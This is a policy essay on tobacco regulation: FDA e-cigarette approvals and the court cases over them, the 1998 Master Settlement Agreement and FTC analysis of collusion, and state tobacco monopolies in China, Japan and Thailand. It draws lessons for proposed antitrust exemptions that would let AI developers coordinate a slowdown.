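Philip Morris, the American market leader, had supported FDA regulation since around 2000 and negotiated over the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

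They had a point, because advertising limits and compliance costs usually favour a large company with a famous brand, and the cut-off date protected products that already sold well. Philip Morris also wanted predictable national rules and a respectable regulator after years of lawsuits, and it hoped for an official way to sell less harmful products.

Philip Morris did not gain a monopoly after the Act. It had about half of the American market both before the Act and in 2014. This is consistent with the Act having helped to freeze the market, but does not prove it, because the company had been far ahead for decades. Health groups knew that Philip Morris expected to benefit, but accepted the deal in return for measures including bans on fruit and candy flavours in cigarettes and on labels such as "light" and "mild".

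### Millions of applications, a few dozen approvals

E-cigarettes were the clearest test of premarket authorisation. The FDA let products already on sale stay on the market for several years before setting a September 2020 deadline for applications. The totals below come from FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026) and cover the five years to September 2024.

| Stage | E-cigarette products |
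|---|---|
| Applications received | 26.6 million |
| Turned away as incomplete on arrival | 19.6 million |
| Turned away for lacking the information needed for a scientific review | 5.2 million |
| Refused after review | 1.3 million |
| Authorised | 34 |

About one product in 780,000 succeeded, but that ratio exaggerates how strict the FDA was, because every combination of flavour, strength and bottle size counts as a product and a single company submitted more than 17 million of them. The FDA warns that the figures are accurate only to within about 10%. Still, only 34 products succeeded, which is very few for a market with thousands on the shelves.

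The FDA received applications for about 25,000 more e-cigarette products in the following year. Koplow (2026) wrote in *CTP Acting Director Statement* that his FDA tobacco centre cut its backlog by about 70% in 2025. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) listed 45 authorised e-cigarette products from five companies. An updated Juul device was added in August, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026).

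About three-quarters of the 45 come from companies that cigarette makers bought or set up. R.J. Reynolds Vapor belongs to BAT, Japan Tobacco bought Logic in 2015, and Altria bought NJOY in 2023 for about $2.75 billion. The FDA had already authorised NJOY's main device by then, so Altria was buying permission to sell as well as a brand. In 2018 cigarette companies were losing the vaping market to start-ups, but because of the approval system they now have most of the legal market.

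Unauthorised products took 69.4% of the money spent on e-cigarettes in US convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops, according to *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026). The study compared scanner data with the FDA's list of authorised products, which then had 39 products. It counted products as authorised if their labels nearly matched one on the list; without that allowance, the share would be 77.5%. The data left out vape shops and online sellers, so the share for the whole market could well be higher. Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal* reported an earlier figure of 86.3%, but it used a different matching method, so the two figures do not show a decline.

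Flavour makes an enormous difference:

| Flavour | Share of e-cigarette spending | Authorised part of that spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 20.8% | 93.1% |
| Menthol | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| All others, such as fruit and candy | 38.8% | 0% |

Almost everyone who wanted a tobacco-flavoured vape bought a legal one. No fruit-flavoured vape was legal at the time, and customers bought illegal ones in ordinary shops. Cheap disposable devices supplied most of this demand, and 97.6% of the money spent on disposables went to unauthorised products. Half of the spending on refill cartridges also went to unauthorised products, and not all of these came from obscure importers. Reynolds, for example, has fought the FDA's refusal of its menthol Vuse cartridges in court.

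Disposable e-cigarettes spread partly because in 2020 the FDA gave priority to removing flavoured cartridges, such as those Juul had made popular, and young users moved to disposables in the same flavours. Monthly sales of disposables rose from 4.0 million in February 2020 to 10.6 million in March 2026, according to NAQC's *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* (2026). Over a six-month period shops sold 6,957 different e-cigarette products, 94% of them disposable. If a regulator removes one of these products, a near-copy may appear under another name a few weeks later.

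### Refusals in court

Many companies sued after the FDA refused their products, mainly over the evidence it required. The FDA had suggested that long-term studies would probably not be necessary, but it then refused flavoured e-cigarettes whose makers had no reliable study showing that these products helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on the evidence it required. The Court sent a narrower question about the companies' marketing plans back to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025) explains. By June 2025 eight appeals courts had upheld FDA refusals and two had overturned some, according to ACS CAN's *Venue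 for Flavored E-Cigarette Cases* (2025).

In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that retailers can also challenge an FDA refusal. Law360's *High Court E-Cig Ruling Opens Door For FDA Challenges* (2025) predicted more cases in the Fifth Circuit, where companies have done best, because a manufacturer based elsewhere can join with a shop in Texas to sue there. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, on the West Coast, upheld another refusal (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Upholds FDA Ban For Flavored And 'Zero-Nicotine' Vapes*, 2026), and within days the Fifth Circuit ruled the other way.

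In *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit accepted that the Supreme Court had ruled out the complaint that the FDA had changed its position. But it held that the FDA's demand for a comparison with tobacco flavours was in effect a general rule, which the agency should have published in draft and opened to public comment. The court cancelled the refusals and told the FDA to reconsider the rule, adopt it properly or find another lawful procedure. The companies gained more time, but did not win authorisation. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Premarket Requirements for Vape Makers Upheld on Appeal* (2026) reported that the same court had upheld the basic application requirements in February, despite small manufacturers' complaints about the burden.

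### The regulator gives ground

The FDA relaxed the system in May 2026, when it authorised mango and blueberry vapes from a small company called Glas. They were the first flavours other than tobacco and menthol to pass. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reported that, according to an internal memo, smokers who used them did not switch from cigarettes at a significantly higher rate than those who used a tobacco-flavoured vape. The FDA reasoned that Glas did not need to show an extra benefit because users have to unlock the device, which should keep teenagers from using it. Menthol products from Juul and NJOY had met the stricter test of showing that benefit.

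Days later the agency published *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026). Unauthorised products remain illegal, but the FDA generally will not prioritise action against an e-cigarette or nicotine pouch whose application has passed the early checks and is waiting for a decision. Flavoured e-cigarettes also need data that would let the FDA judge their effect on public health. The agency wrote that it "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product". In practice, a company that has applied properly can now sell its product before the FDA has decided whether the product does more good than harm.

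*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (AP, 2026) reports that some of the FDA's tobacco officials learned of this policy only the night before its publication. The FDA published it without the usual public comment period. Industry lobbyists close to the White House had complained for months about the FDA's commissioner, who resigned the same month the policy was published. Richardson (2026), in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass*, called it "a gift to Big Tobacco". Health groups have challenged the policy in court, according to the Tobacco Law Blog.

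The case for the policy is that it separates companies that submit serious applications from those that ignore the law, and directs scarce inspectors to the latter. That is sensible if the FDA pursues the lawbreakers and decides the pending applications soon, but the large companies say it has done neither. Altria and Reynolds own most of the authorised products. Even so, their vaping and pouch businesses now want a court to strike down the premarket review rule, because reviews run far beyond the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. A licence protects its holder from competitors only if the government also stops unlicensed sales.

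### The health case for product approval

The best argument for premarket review is that, before it existed, no agency could demand proof that new filtered and low-tar cigarettes were safer. Under the 2009 Act, a company has to show that a new product would benefit public health, and it needs separate permission to advertise the product as less harmful than others. Many of the refused e-cigarettes came in sweet flavours that appeal to teenagers, and their makers had no good evidence that those flavours helped adults to stop smoking.

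Teenage vaping has also fallen. The FDA counted as many as 2.55 million young users in 2022 and 1.63 million in 2024. The agency has linked the decline since 2019 to stricter enforcement, which may explain part of it. But unauthorised products still dominated sales in this period, so their removal from shops cannot explain most of the fall.

The strongest criticism also concerns health. Cigarettes kill far more people than e-cigarettes, and every obstacle to a safer substitute helps to preserve the cigarette trade. Before May 2026, a smoker who would switch only to a mango vape had no legal option. Illegal vapes may have helped some people to quit, but nobody had checked their ingredients or batteries. The FDA can reasonably reply that manufacturers should have to prove that the benefits of a flavour which attracts teenagers justify selling it. It is much harder to defend requiring that proof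 for e-cigarettes while exempting the cigarettes they might replace.

E-cigarettes also show why the cigarette controls have worked better. A smuggled cigarette is mostly a cheaper version of something that any smoker can buy legally, so most smokers stay with the legal product unless the price difference is large. The American authorisation system left no legal version of flavoured vapes, even though demand was strong and factories in China could make them cheaply. Ordinary shops sold the illegal vapes, so customers did not have to find a smuggler. Open-weight AI models could be even harder to control, because users can copy them without a factory.

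Enforcement also depends on whether a government can reach the seller. Juul, which had American offices, investors and a valuable name, dropped its mango, mint and creme flavours in 2019, although such flavours had brought in most of its sales. It has since paid roughly $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenage use. The disposable brands that took over its young customers sold the same flavours, and many of their makers had few assets in the United States for a court to seize.

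## What did the American settlement with four cigarette makers achieve?

In November 1998 the four companies that made nearly all American cigarettes signed a contract with 46 states, the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA). Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and gave up much of their advertising, and the states dropped their lawsuits. The MSA is a clear example of governments bargaining with a few dominant firms. It replaced a more ambitious deal from June 1997 that failed because Congress did not pass the legislation it required.

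### The lawsuits and the 1997 proposal

For decades, smokers who sued cigarette companies lost, partly because packs had carried health warnings since the 1960s. In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general sued to recover what Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had spent on treating smokers. The companies could argue that a smoker had known the risk, but that defence was much weaker against a state. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) adds that a paralegal had taken more than 4,000 pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, which indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and health. Philip Morris was defending 230 cases at the end of 1996 and 530 a year later.

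On 20 June 1997 the largest tobacco companies, most of the attorneys general and a group of trial lawyers agreed on a national deal. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall fast enough. In return Congress would ban class actions and punitive damages against them and cap what they paid each year in other cases. Congress would also exempt them from antitrust law so that they could "jointly confer, coordinate or act in concert" to reduce teenage smoking. The Justice Department would have to approve their general plan, but not the specific actions they took under it.

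Anti-smoking groups had stayed out of the negotiations and now lobbied for tougher terms. The Senate's version, the McCain bill, ended up with higher payments and fewer protections for the companies. The companies withdrew their support and attacked the bill on television as a huge tax increase, and it died on 17 June 1998.

### What the antitrust exemption would have been worth

Members of Congress had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, what the 1997 deal would do to prices and profits. FTC staff answered in *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Industry Settlement* (1997), which did not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views.

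The staff first assumed that the companies would coordinate no better than before and would add the cost of the settlement to their prices. From 2002 the payment would be 62 cents a pack. The companies would save about 5 cents a pack on advertising and lawyers, so the settlement would raise the price by 57 cents. A separate federal tax increase of 15 cents would bring the total to 72 cents. The companies would sell fewer cigarettes at the higher price and also owed $10 billion at the start, so their after-tax profits over 25 years would fall by about 17% in present value, which gives less weight to money that arrives later.

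That loss was about $10 billion, which was cheap for protection against lawsuits. The staff extrapolated from a Wall Street estimate for Philip Morris and suggested that the protection might be worth $150 billion to $200 billion to the industry.

The staff then supposed that the deal would help the companies coordinate. If they raised prices by twice as much as their costs had risen, they would earn $123 billion more after tax over 25 years than under the settlement without the extra coordination, a gain of $56 billion in present value. Compared with no settlement, they would be about $46 billion ahead in present value. The staff described this outcome as possible but uncertain.

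This simplified example uses some of the staff's inputs to show where the money would come from. A pack costs $1.90, of which 32 cents is profit, and the companies together sell 100 packs. The new payment is 62 cents a pack. The elasticity of demand is −0.4, so a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 0.4%. Sales at a new price *p* are therefore 100 × (*p* ÷ 1.90)^−0.4. The example leaves out profit taxes, the initial $10 billion, the savings on advertising and the long-term decline in smoking.

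| What all the companies do | Price | Packs sold | Profit per pack | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell as before, with no payment | $1.90 | 100 | $0.32 | $32.00 |
| Raise the price by the payment | $2.52 | 89.3 | $0.32 | $28.58 |
| Raise the price by twice the payment | $3.14 | 81.8 | $0.94 | $76.89 |

If the companies only pass on the payment, they lose about 11% of their profit because they sell fewer packs. If they all add another 62 cents, they lose more customers but earn almost three times as much on each remaining pack, and total profit more than doubles. Adding just over 4 cents beyond the payment would restore their original profit.

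The companies had not already done this because each had a reason to undercut the others. At $3.14, a company that cut its price by 10 cents would earn 84 cents a pack instead of 94. It would make more money overall if its sales rose by more than 12%, which it could achieve by taking customers from its rivals. Liggett, the smallest of the five main producers, seemed to be holding prices down in this way. With an antitrust exemption, the larger companies could have agreed on a price and compensated Liggett for agreeing to it, for instance by making its settlement payments.

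FTC staff also concluded that the companies hardly needed the exemption. If a law required each of them to make the payments and obey the advertising limits, each could comply without discussing it with the others. A neutral third party could collect their sales figures and work out what each owed.

The companies replied in October 1997 that prices would rise much further, from $1.82 a pack to $3.34 by 2007, and that profits would be lower than FTC staff expected. The staff answered that this $1.52 increase included ten years of ordinary inflation. At 3% inflation, $3.34 in 2007 is worth 3.34 ÷ 1.03^10 = $2.49 in 1997 money, a real increase of 67 cents. At 2.5% inflation the real increase is 79 cents, so the staff's 72 cents lies between the two.

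In their profit estimate, the companies increased the settlement payment for inflation, from 62 to 83 cents, but subtracted it from a retail price that they had not adjusted for inflation. They also objected, more reasonably, that sales would fall faster than the staff had assumed. But when the staff used the companies' own assumptions about demand, closer coordination was still worth $40 billion in present value. The companies did not discuss the effect of the antitrust exemption in their reply.

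### The 1998 agreement

After Congress failed to act, the companies settled with the states directly. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already made separate deals worth a combined $36.8 billion, and the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) covered the other 46 states.

| | 1997 proposal | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Act of Congress, never passed | Contract with 46 states |
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | About $206 billion |
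| Class actions and punitive damages | Banned | Still possible |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | No |
| Makers that did not join | Pay almost 50% more per pack, refundable after 35 years | Pay about the same per pack, refundable after 25 years |

The MSA payments continue indefinitely and depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell. *Public Policy and Market Competition* (Ciliberto and Kuminoff, 2010) shows that the formula works much like a tax. If sales fall to 10% below their 1997 level, the part of the payment that depends on volume falls by 9.8%. By 2002, the MSA and the related settlements were equivalent to a tax of 44 cents a pack.

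Viscusi and Hersch (2009) argue in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* that charging for each future pack was an odd way to punish past misconduct. In a competitive market, a company cannot recover a fixed fine by raising its prices, so its shareholders have to pay. A charge on each future pack falls mainly on smokers, the people the companies had allegedly deceived. It also gave the states the equivalent of a tax increase that no legislature had voted for. But a higher price discourages smoking, and the states could collect more over time than the companies could have paid at once.

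Bulow and Klemperer had made a similar criticism of the 1997 proposal, which they estimated would cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profits while bringing the government about $13 billion. The companies, the states and the lawyers would all do well, and smokers would pay for it. They thought the separate state deals were worse in one respect, because one state could collect money from smokers all over the country.

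The MSA banned cartoons, outdoor advertising, branded merchandise, payments for showing cigarettes in films, and marketing aimed at young people. It also restricted sponsorship and closed the industry's two main trade associations, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. The companies promised not to lobby against measures to reduce youth smoking.

Spending on newspaper, magazine and outdoor advertisements then fell sharply, although total marketing spending rose. By 2005, 93% of the total went on discounts, coupons and other offers that made cigarettes cheaper, up from 76% in 1998. Viscusi and Hersch therefore reject the common claim that the rise in total spending proves the advertising limits failed. But the discounts did reduce the effect of higher list prices.

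Disclosure may have been the most lasting achievement. Minnesota's separate settlement put the documents from its case online, so later plaintiffs could use them without fighting for each one in court. A licence could have required the companies to hand over their internal research much earlier, but no American regulator had that power over cigarettes at the time.

### Outsiders and state budgets

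A company that had not signed the agreement could have undercut those that had. The tobacco in a pack cost 8 or 9 cents and the packaging 3 or 4, so avoiding a charge of about 40 cents would have been a large advantage. To prevent this, the agreement led the states to pass escrow laws. A manufacturer that has not signed must pay a similar amount per pack into an account, and after 25 years it can recover any money that has not been used to pay damages for misconduct.

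Without such a rule, many smokers would have switched to cheap exempt brands, and the price increase would have reduced smoking less. But the rule also applies to companies that have never deceived anyone, and would apply even to a new company selling a completely safe cigarette. One newcomer, the Carolina Tobacco Company, complained that the payments threatened its profitability. By mid-2003 about 40 more companies had joined the agreement.

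The states spent little of the settlement money on reducing smoking. About 3.5% went to tobacco control, and almost a third to health programmes in general. Tennessee used its whole share to balance its budget, and Kentucky gave half of its share to support tobacco farmers. Some states wanted the money sooner, so between 2000 and 2005 they raised $16 billion by selling bonds that they would repay from future tobacco payments.

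The bonds that states sold against their future settlement payments gave them a financial interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 Philip Morris lost an Illinois class action over "light" cigarettes and faced having to post a $12 billion appeal bond. Investors feared that the company would miss its next settlement payment, the value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20%, and California cancelled a planned bond sale. The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. A government that has borrowed against a company's future sales will hesitate to stop those sales, so a licence may give its regulator less leverage.

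### Prices rose by more than the payments

The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack immediately after they signed the settlement. Between 1997 and the end of 2002, the average price rose by more than a dollar, excluding increases in state and federal taxes. The settlement payments came to about 44 cents a pack, so the companies had raised prices by more than twice the payment. FTC staff had modelled a rise of roughly this size as the result of much closer coordination, and the companies achieved it without an antitrust exemption.

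Part of the explanation may be that prices were unusually low to begin with. In April 1993 Philip Morris cut the price of Marlboro by 40 cents, which started a price war, and prices stayed fairly flat until 1997. They might have recovered without the settlement.

Ciliberto and Kuminoff tested whether the companies had begun to act together. They estimated how smokers respond to prices, allowing for addiction, from sales records for 291 kinds of packs and cartons at five supermarkets in Knoxville, Tennessee, between 1993 and 2002. They then predicted what the companies would charge if they competed and if they colluded, depending on how far ahead the companies looked.

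Only the model in which companies colluded and considered profits far into the future fitted the prices from 2000 to 2002. For 2002 it predicted a median price of $2.67, and the actual price was $2.66. The equivalent model of competition predicted $3.19. Colluding companies would charge less because they have more reason to keep smokers addicted, since as a group they get a smoker's future business whichever brand the smoker chooses.

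This evidence is only suggestive. The 95% interval around the $2.67 ran from $1.95 to $3.42, so the collusion model would have passed the test at a wide range of prices. The result also depends on assuming that the lowest prices in the price war equaled the companies' costs. When the paper used lower costs from company accounts, the model of far-sighted competition fitted about as well. Neither version could explain prices before the settlement. Firms can also raise prices together without any explicit or illegal agreement, as the cigarette companies often had.

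Viscusi and Hersch found that market concentration stayed stable, but this does not show that the firms were still competing hard. If they all raised their prices by a dollar, their market shares might hardly change.

### The effect on smoking

Smoking had been declining for more than 30 years before the MSA. The average American adult smoked 4,345 cigarettes in 1963 and 2,423 in 1997, according to Bulow and Klemperer, a decline of about 1.7% a year. At that pace, consumption per adult would have fallen another 8% by 2002 without any settlement.

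The price increase should have added to this. With the staff's elasticity of −0.4 and a starting price of $1.90, a rise of 44 cents would reduce sales by about 8%, and a rise of a dollar by about 16%. The larger reduction can be attributed to the MSA only if the MSA caused the whole increase. Both estimates are rough, and they can't simply be added to the older trend because it already includes the effect of earlier price rises.

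At the same time, states raised their own cigarette taxes, more workplaces and restaurants banned smoking, and public attitudes grew more hostile. The settlement's advertising limits may have mattered most for children who had not yet started smoking, whose lower smoking rates would take years to show up in total sales. The settlement probably reduced smoking, mainly by making it more expensive, but national sales figures don't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

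### Antitrust protection for AI developers

Some AI developers now want a version of the exemption that the cigarette companies failed to get. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported his warning that AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

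Congress has considered something much narrower. A July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect AI companies that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

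The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded to the broader request by saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He objected that the regulations would keep out new rivals while the exemption let the existing companies cooperate. The 1997 tobacco deal combined the same two elements, with its extra charges on outsiders and its permission to coordinate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the companies' request "a ruse", but accepts that safety talks could take place under a different structure.

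The companies face a legal risk, whatever their motives. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a proposed arrangement. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Guidance would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because, as FTC staff pointed out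 in 1997, advice from the agencies cannot stop private parties from suing. AI companies already face such a suit.

Higher cigarette prices reduce smoking, so even an illegal price agreement among cigarette makers would have served a health goal. Raising the price of AI, however, does not make a dangerous model safe, so an antitrust exemption for AI developers could forbid all discussion of prices and customers without losing any of its safety benefit.

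Developers could still profit from a joint slowdown. They would lose sales of the delayed models, but they would spend less on racing each other and be under less pressure to improve their existing models or cut prices. FTC staff assumed that the cigarette companies would save money in a similar way under the 1997 deal, which restricted advertising for all of them at once, though the companies disputed this. Officials could compare a rise in cigarette prices with a payment of 62 cents, but they have no comparable figure for how many months of delay a safety concern justifies.

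Agreements about testing are easier to keep from limiting competition, because companies that share details of a cyberattack, or adopt a common test for dangerous capabilities, can still compete to release a better model first. An agreement to slow down limits competition directly, and the Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to such agreements. In its 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision, it rejected the argument that competitive bidding for engineering work would endanger the public. One of the Chamber's contributors cited the case as a reason to doubt that the agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all.

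The FTC staff's advice about cigarettes also applies to AI. If Congress required every developer to pass the same test before release, each could comply separately and none would need an antitrust exemption. The staff accepted that a narrow exemption might be necessary if a court struck down the legal limits on advertising and the cigarette companies wanted to follow those limits voluntarily. AI developers are in a similar position as long as no federal law sets the pace or the tests.

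Congress has written narrow antitrust exemptions before. A 1990 law gave the television industry three years to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence, but did not protect boycotts. The Defense Production Act allows wider agreements between companies for national defence, but requires public notice of meetings and lets officials from the FTC and the Justice Department take part. An AI exemption modelled on these laws would name the permitted conduct, expire after a few years and have officials attend the companies' meetings.

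Even a well-designed exemption would only help the companies that wanted to cooperate. The cigarette settlement could work with a few small producers outside it, and the escrow laws applied to anyone who sold cigarettes in the states that had signed. But an AI slowdown could fail if one capable developer carried on, and American law might have little power over a developer in another country.

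## Have state monopolies controlled tobacco better?

A government that owns a cigarette company can order it to stop advertising, sell fewer cigarettes and earn less, without having to sue it or negotiate a settlement. Trinity College Dublin's *Behind a smokescreen* makes a version of this argument, that a state owner can make decisions without worrying about shareholders' short-term expectations. Many governments could try this. According to The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025), 17 countries and Taiwan hold stakes in companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes.

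Few state monopolies have used their power to restrict tobacco. Vietnam decided in 2007 to cap the tobacco leaf grown for its home market, but it was also investing heavily in tobacco production and planned to export any surplus. The usual obstacle is that governments want the revenue. Spain's crown set up a tobacco monopoly in 1636, and many empires copied it because selling a popular product was easier than taxing the population directly.

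A government's need for revenue can sometimes support public health. Suppose a state monopoly sells 100 packs at $3 each, and the government receives $2.10 of each sale as tax or profit. The monopoly then raises the price by 20%, to $3.60. If demand has the elasticity of −0.4 that the Federal Trade Commission's staff used for American smokers, sales fall to 100 × 1.2^−0.4 = 93 packs. The government now receives $2.70 a pack, or $251 in total instead of $210. A finance ministry that cares only about revenue should therefore favor the higher price, as a health ministry would.

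The two ministries disagree about measures that reduce smoking without raising the price, such as smoke-free restaurants, graphic warnings and help with quitting. Each unsold pack costs the government $2.10. A government that taxes private cigarette companies also loses money on each unsold pack, but it loses only the tax, not the profit.

### China: one body regulates and sells

China's State Tobacco Monopoly Administration both regulates the industry and runs the China National Tobacco Corporation, which sells nearly all of the country's cigarettes. Ma (2026), in *China has the most smokers in the world*, reports that the industry's profits and taxes reached a record 1.65 trillion yuan ($243.5 billion) in 2025, up 3.5% in a year. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reports that this was roughly 7% of government revenue and nearly as much as the official defence budget. The government could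 collect much of this money by taxing private companies, so the figure overstates what it gains from ownership. But *Matthew Kohrman Quoted in the New York Times on Rising Cigarette Consumption*, from Stanford's APARC, notes that the government has come to depend more on tobacco as its income from land sales has declined.

Cigarette consumption in China rose by 39% between 2003 and 2023, while it fell by 26% in the rest of the world. *China is smoking* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report by Joy Dong. Their original source is an organisation founded by former Chinese public health officials.

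Survey results are more favourable. *Smoking Prevalence in Urban and Rural Areas* (2025), based on interviews with 193,007 people, found that 23.2% of those aged 15 and over smoked in 2024, down from 26.6% in 2018. The rate was 43.9% among men and 1.8% among women. If the overall rate kept falling at the same pace, it would be about 19.8% in 2030, just under the official target of 20%. Guo Yanhong, a health vice-minister, sounded less sure, saying in 2025 that there was "still a long way ahead", according to China Daily.

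The survey also accounts for only about two-thirds of the cigarettes sold in China. It found that 23.2% of people aged 15 and over smoke, averaging 15.8 cigarettes a day. China has roughly 1.2 billion people in that age group, so they would smoke about 1.6 trillion cigarettes a year, but China sells about 2.4 trillion. Some gap is normal because smokers commonly understate how much they smoke and people give cartons as gifts, but a gap this large makes the falling smoking rate weaker evidence of success than it looks.

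Chen (2026) reports in *Ban on smoking in public places an uphill task* that China still has no national law against smoking in public places, two decades after joining the FCTC, the tobacco control treaty. Shanghai has some of the country's strictest local rules, but Chen found people smoking on the stairs of a hospital there. The Examination reports that China has routinely included three or more China Tobacco employees in its delegations to treaty meetings and that the government let the company weaken the treaty's Chinese translation.

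Until 2018 the ministry that supervised the monopoly also led the treaty's implementation. The health commission then took over that role, but China Tobacco has a seat on the committee that sets tobacco control policy. In August 2020 the company's head visited the leaders of Chongqing, a municipality of 32 million people that was preparing to ban smoking in indoor public places. The law it adopted a month later exempted restaurants, hotels and bars, according to an investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. The company had long wanted this exemption, though the timing does not prove that the visit caused it. Murphy and Crossley (2019), in *Smoking cessation*, describe this kind of lobbying in China and Japan as shadowy dialogues between officials. Such lobbying is harder to expose than a private company's because it takes place within the government.

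A pack of cigarettes in China costs about $3, a third of the American price, which is odd because a state that wants revenue has reason to charge more. According to *国家开始严格控烟是何原因* (2026), a Chinese health article, researchers at a Chinese conference in 2021 estimated that a pack would have to cost 59 yuan to meet the 2030 target, 43 yuan more than in 2020. In the same article, a researcher at the monopoly objects that a higher tax would encourage counterfeiting. The researcher also objects that smokers are so dependent that the tax would raise revenue more than it reduced smoking, though that would give a finance ministry a good reason to raise it.

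The national treasury's interest therefore cannot explain the low prices by itself, and local interests probably contribute. Zhan Shaohua, a sociologist quoted in NTU's *Hooked on tobacco* (2026), says that tobacco is an important source of tax revenue for some local governments, which are short of money and have little reason to tighten control. The monopoly can also decide whether a tax increase affects smokers. It absorbed an increase in 2009, so retail prices hardly changed. It passed on the next one, in 2015, and sales fell for a while. China has not raised the tax since.

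### Japan: a shareholder with business abroad

Japan's government has sold most of the shares in its former monopoly, Japan Tobacco, but it still owns more than a third. The company sells cigarettes, including Winston and Camel, in about 130 countries, so the Japanese state earns money from smokers in places where it has no responsibility for public health. The Examination reports that Japan's foreign ministry complained when Bangladesh raised taxes that affected the company.

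Within Japan, the law gave the government conflicting duties. The Tobacco Business Law of 1984 aims for sound growth of the industry and stable revenue, and the finance ministry oversees both the state's shares in Japan Tobacco and the industry. He, Takeuchi and Yano (2010), in *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, report that all three of the company's chief executives in the 15 years after 1985 had been senior finance ministry or tax officials. Around 2000, the health ministry proposed halving smoking by 2010. The finance and agriculture ministries and the industry objected, and the national health plan went ahead without a target for reducing adult smoking. Japan at first sent mainly health officials to the FCTC negotiations, but by the sixth session the finance ministry had as many delegates as the health ministry. The delegation successfully argued for more optional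 wording.

Smoking in Japan fell anyway, from 35.1% of adults in 1996 to 25.7% in 2008 according to He and colleagues, and to around 15% in the early 2020s according to national surveys. Over this period the population aged, taxes rose and people worried more about their health. In 2012 the government set a target of 12% by 2022, which it missed. The state's shareholding may have slowed the decline, but we can't observe how fast smoking would have fallen without it.

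Even a minority state stake can create a conflict of interest for officials. In Bangladesh, the state holds shares in the local British American Tobacco company, and senior civil servants sit on its board. *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* quotes an interviewee who asked how these officials could do their public duties, and others who thought that such ties helped to explain favourable taxes. These opinions do not establish what the tax would have been without these ties.

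### Thailand: a firewall inside the state

Thailand also has a state cigarette company, run by the finance ministry, but it does not help make health policy. A committee chaired by the health ministry handles tobacco control, and the law bars anyone from a ministry or agency with a potential conflict of interest from sitting on the committee.

The arrangement developed alongside foreign competition. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* (Amul, Tan and van der Eijk, 2020) describes how American cigarette exporters lobbied the US Trade Representative to bring the case that ended Thailand's import ban. The 1990 ruling left Thailand free to restrict advertising and tax cigarettes, as long as it treated foreign and Thai brands alike. Thailand passed a tobacco control law in 1992. Philip Morris International cultivated relationships with politicians and scientists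 as its share of the market grew to half.

Thailand then required graphic warnings and plain packaging and raised its taxes. Amul and colleagues count eight industry lawsuits against the government over warnings and other controls. Between 2013 and 2022 the state company's sales fell by half. Some of its customers switched to Philip Morris brands or smuggled cigarettes, so the drop in sales exaggerates the health gain. The smoking rate, a better measure, fell from about 32% of people aged 15 and over in 1991 to about 17% in 2021.

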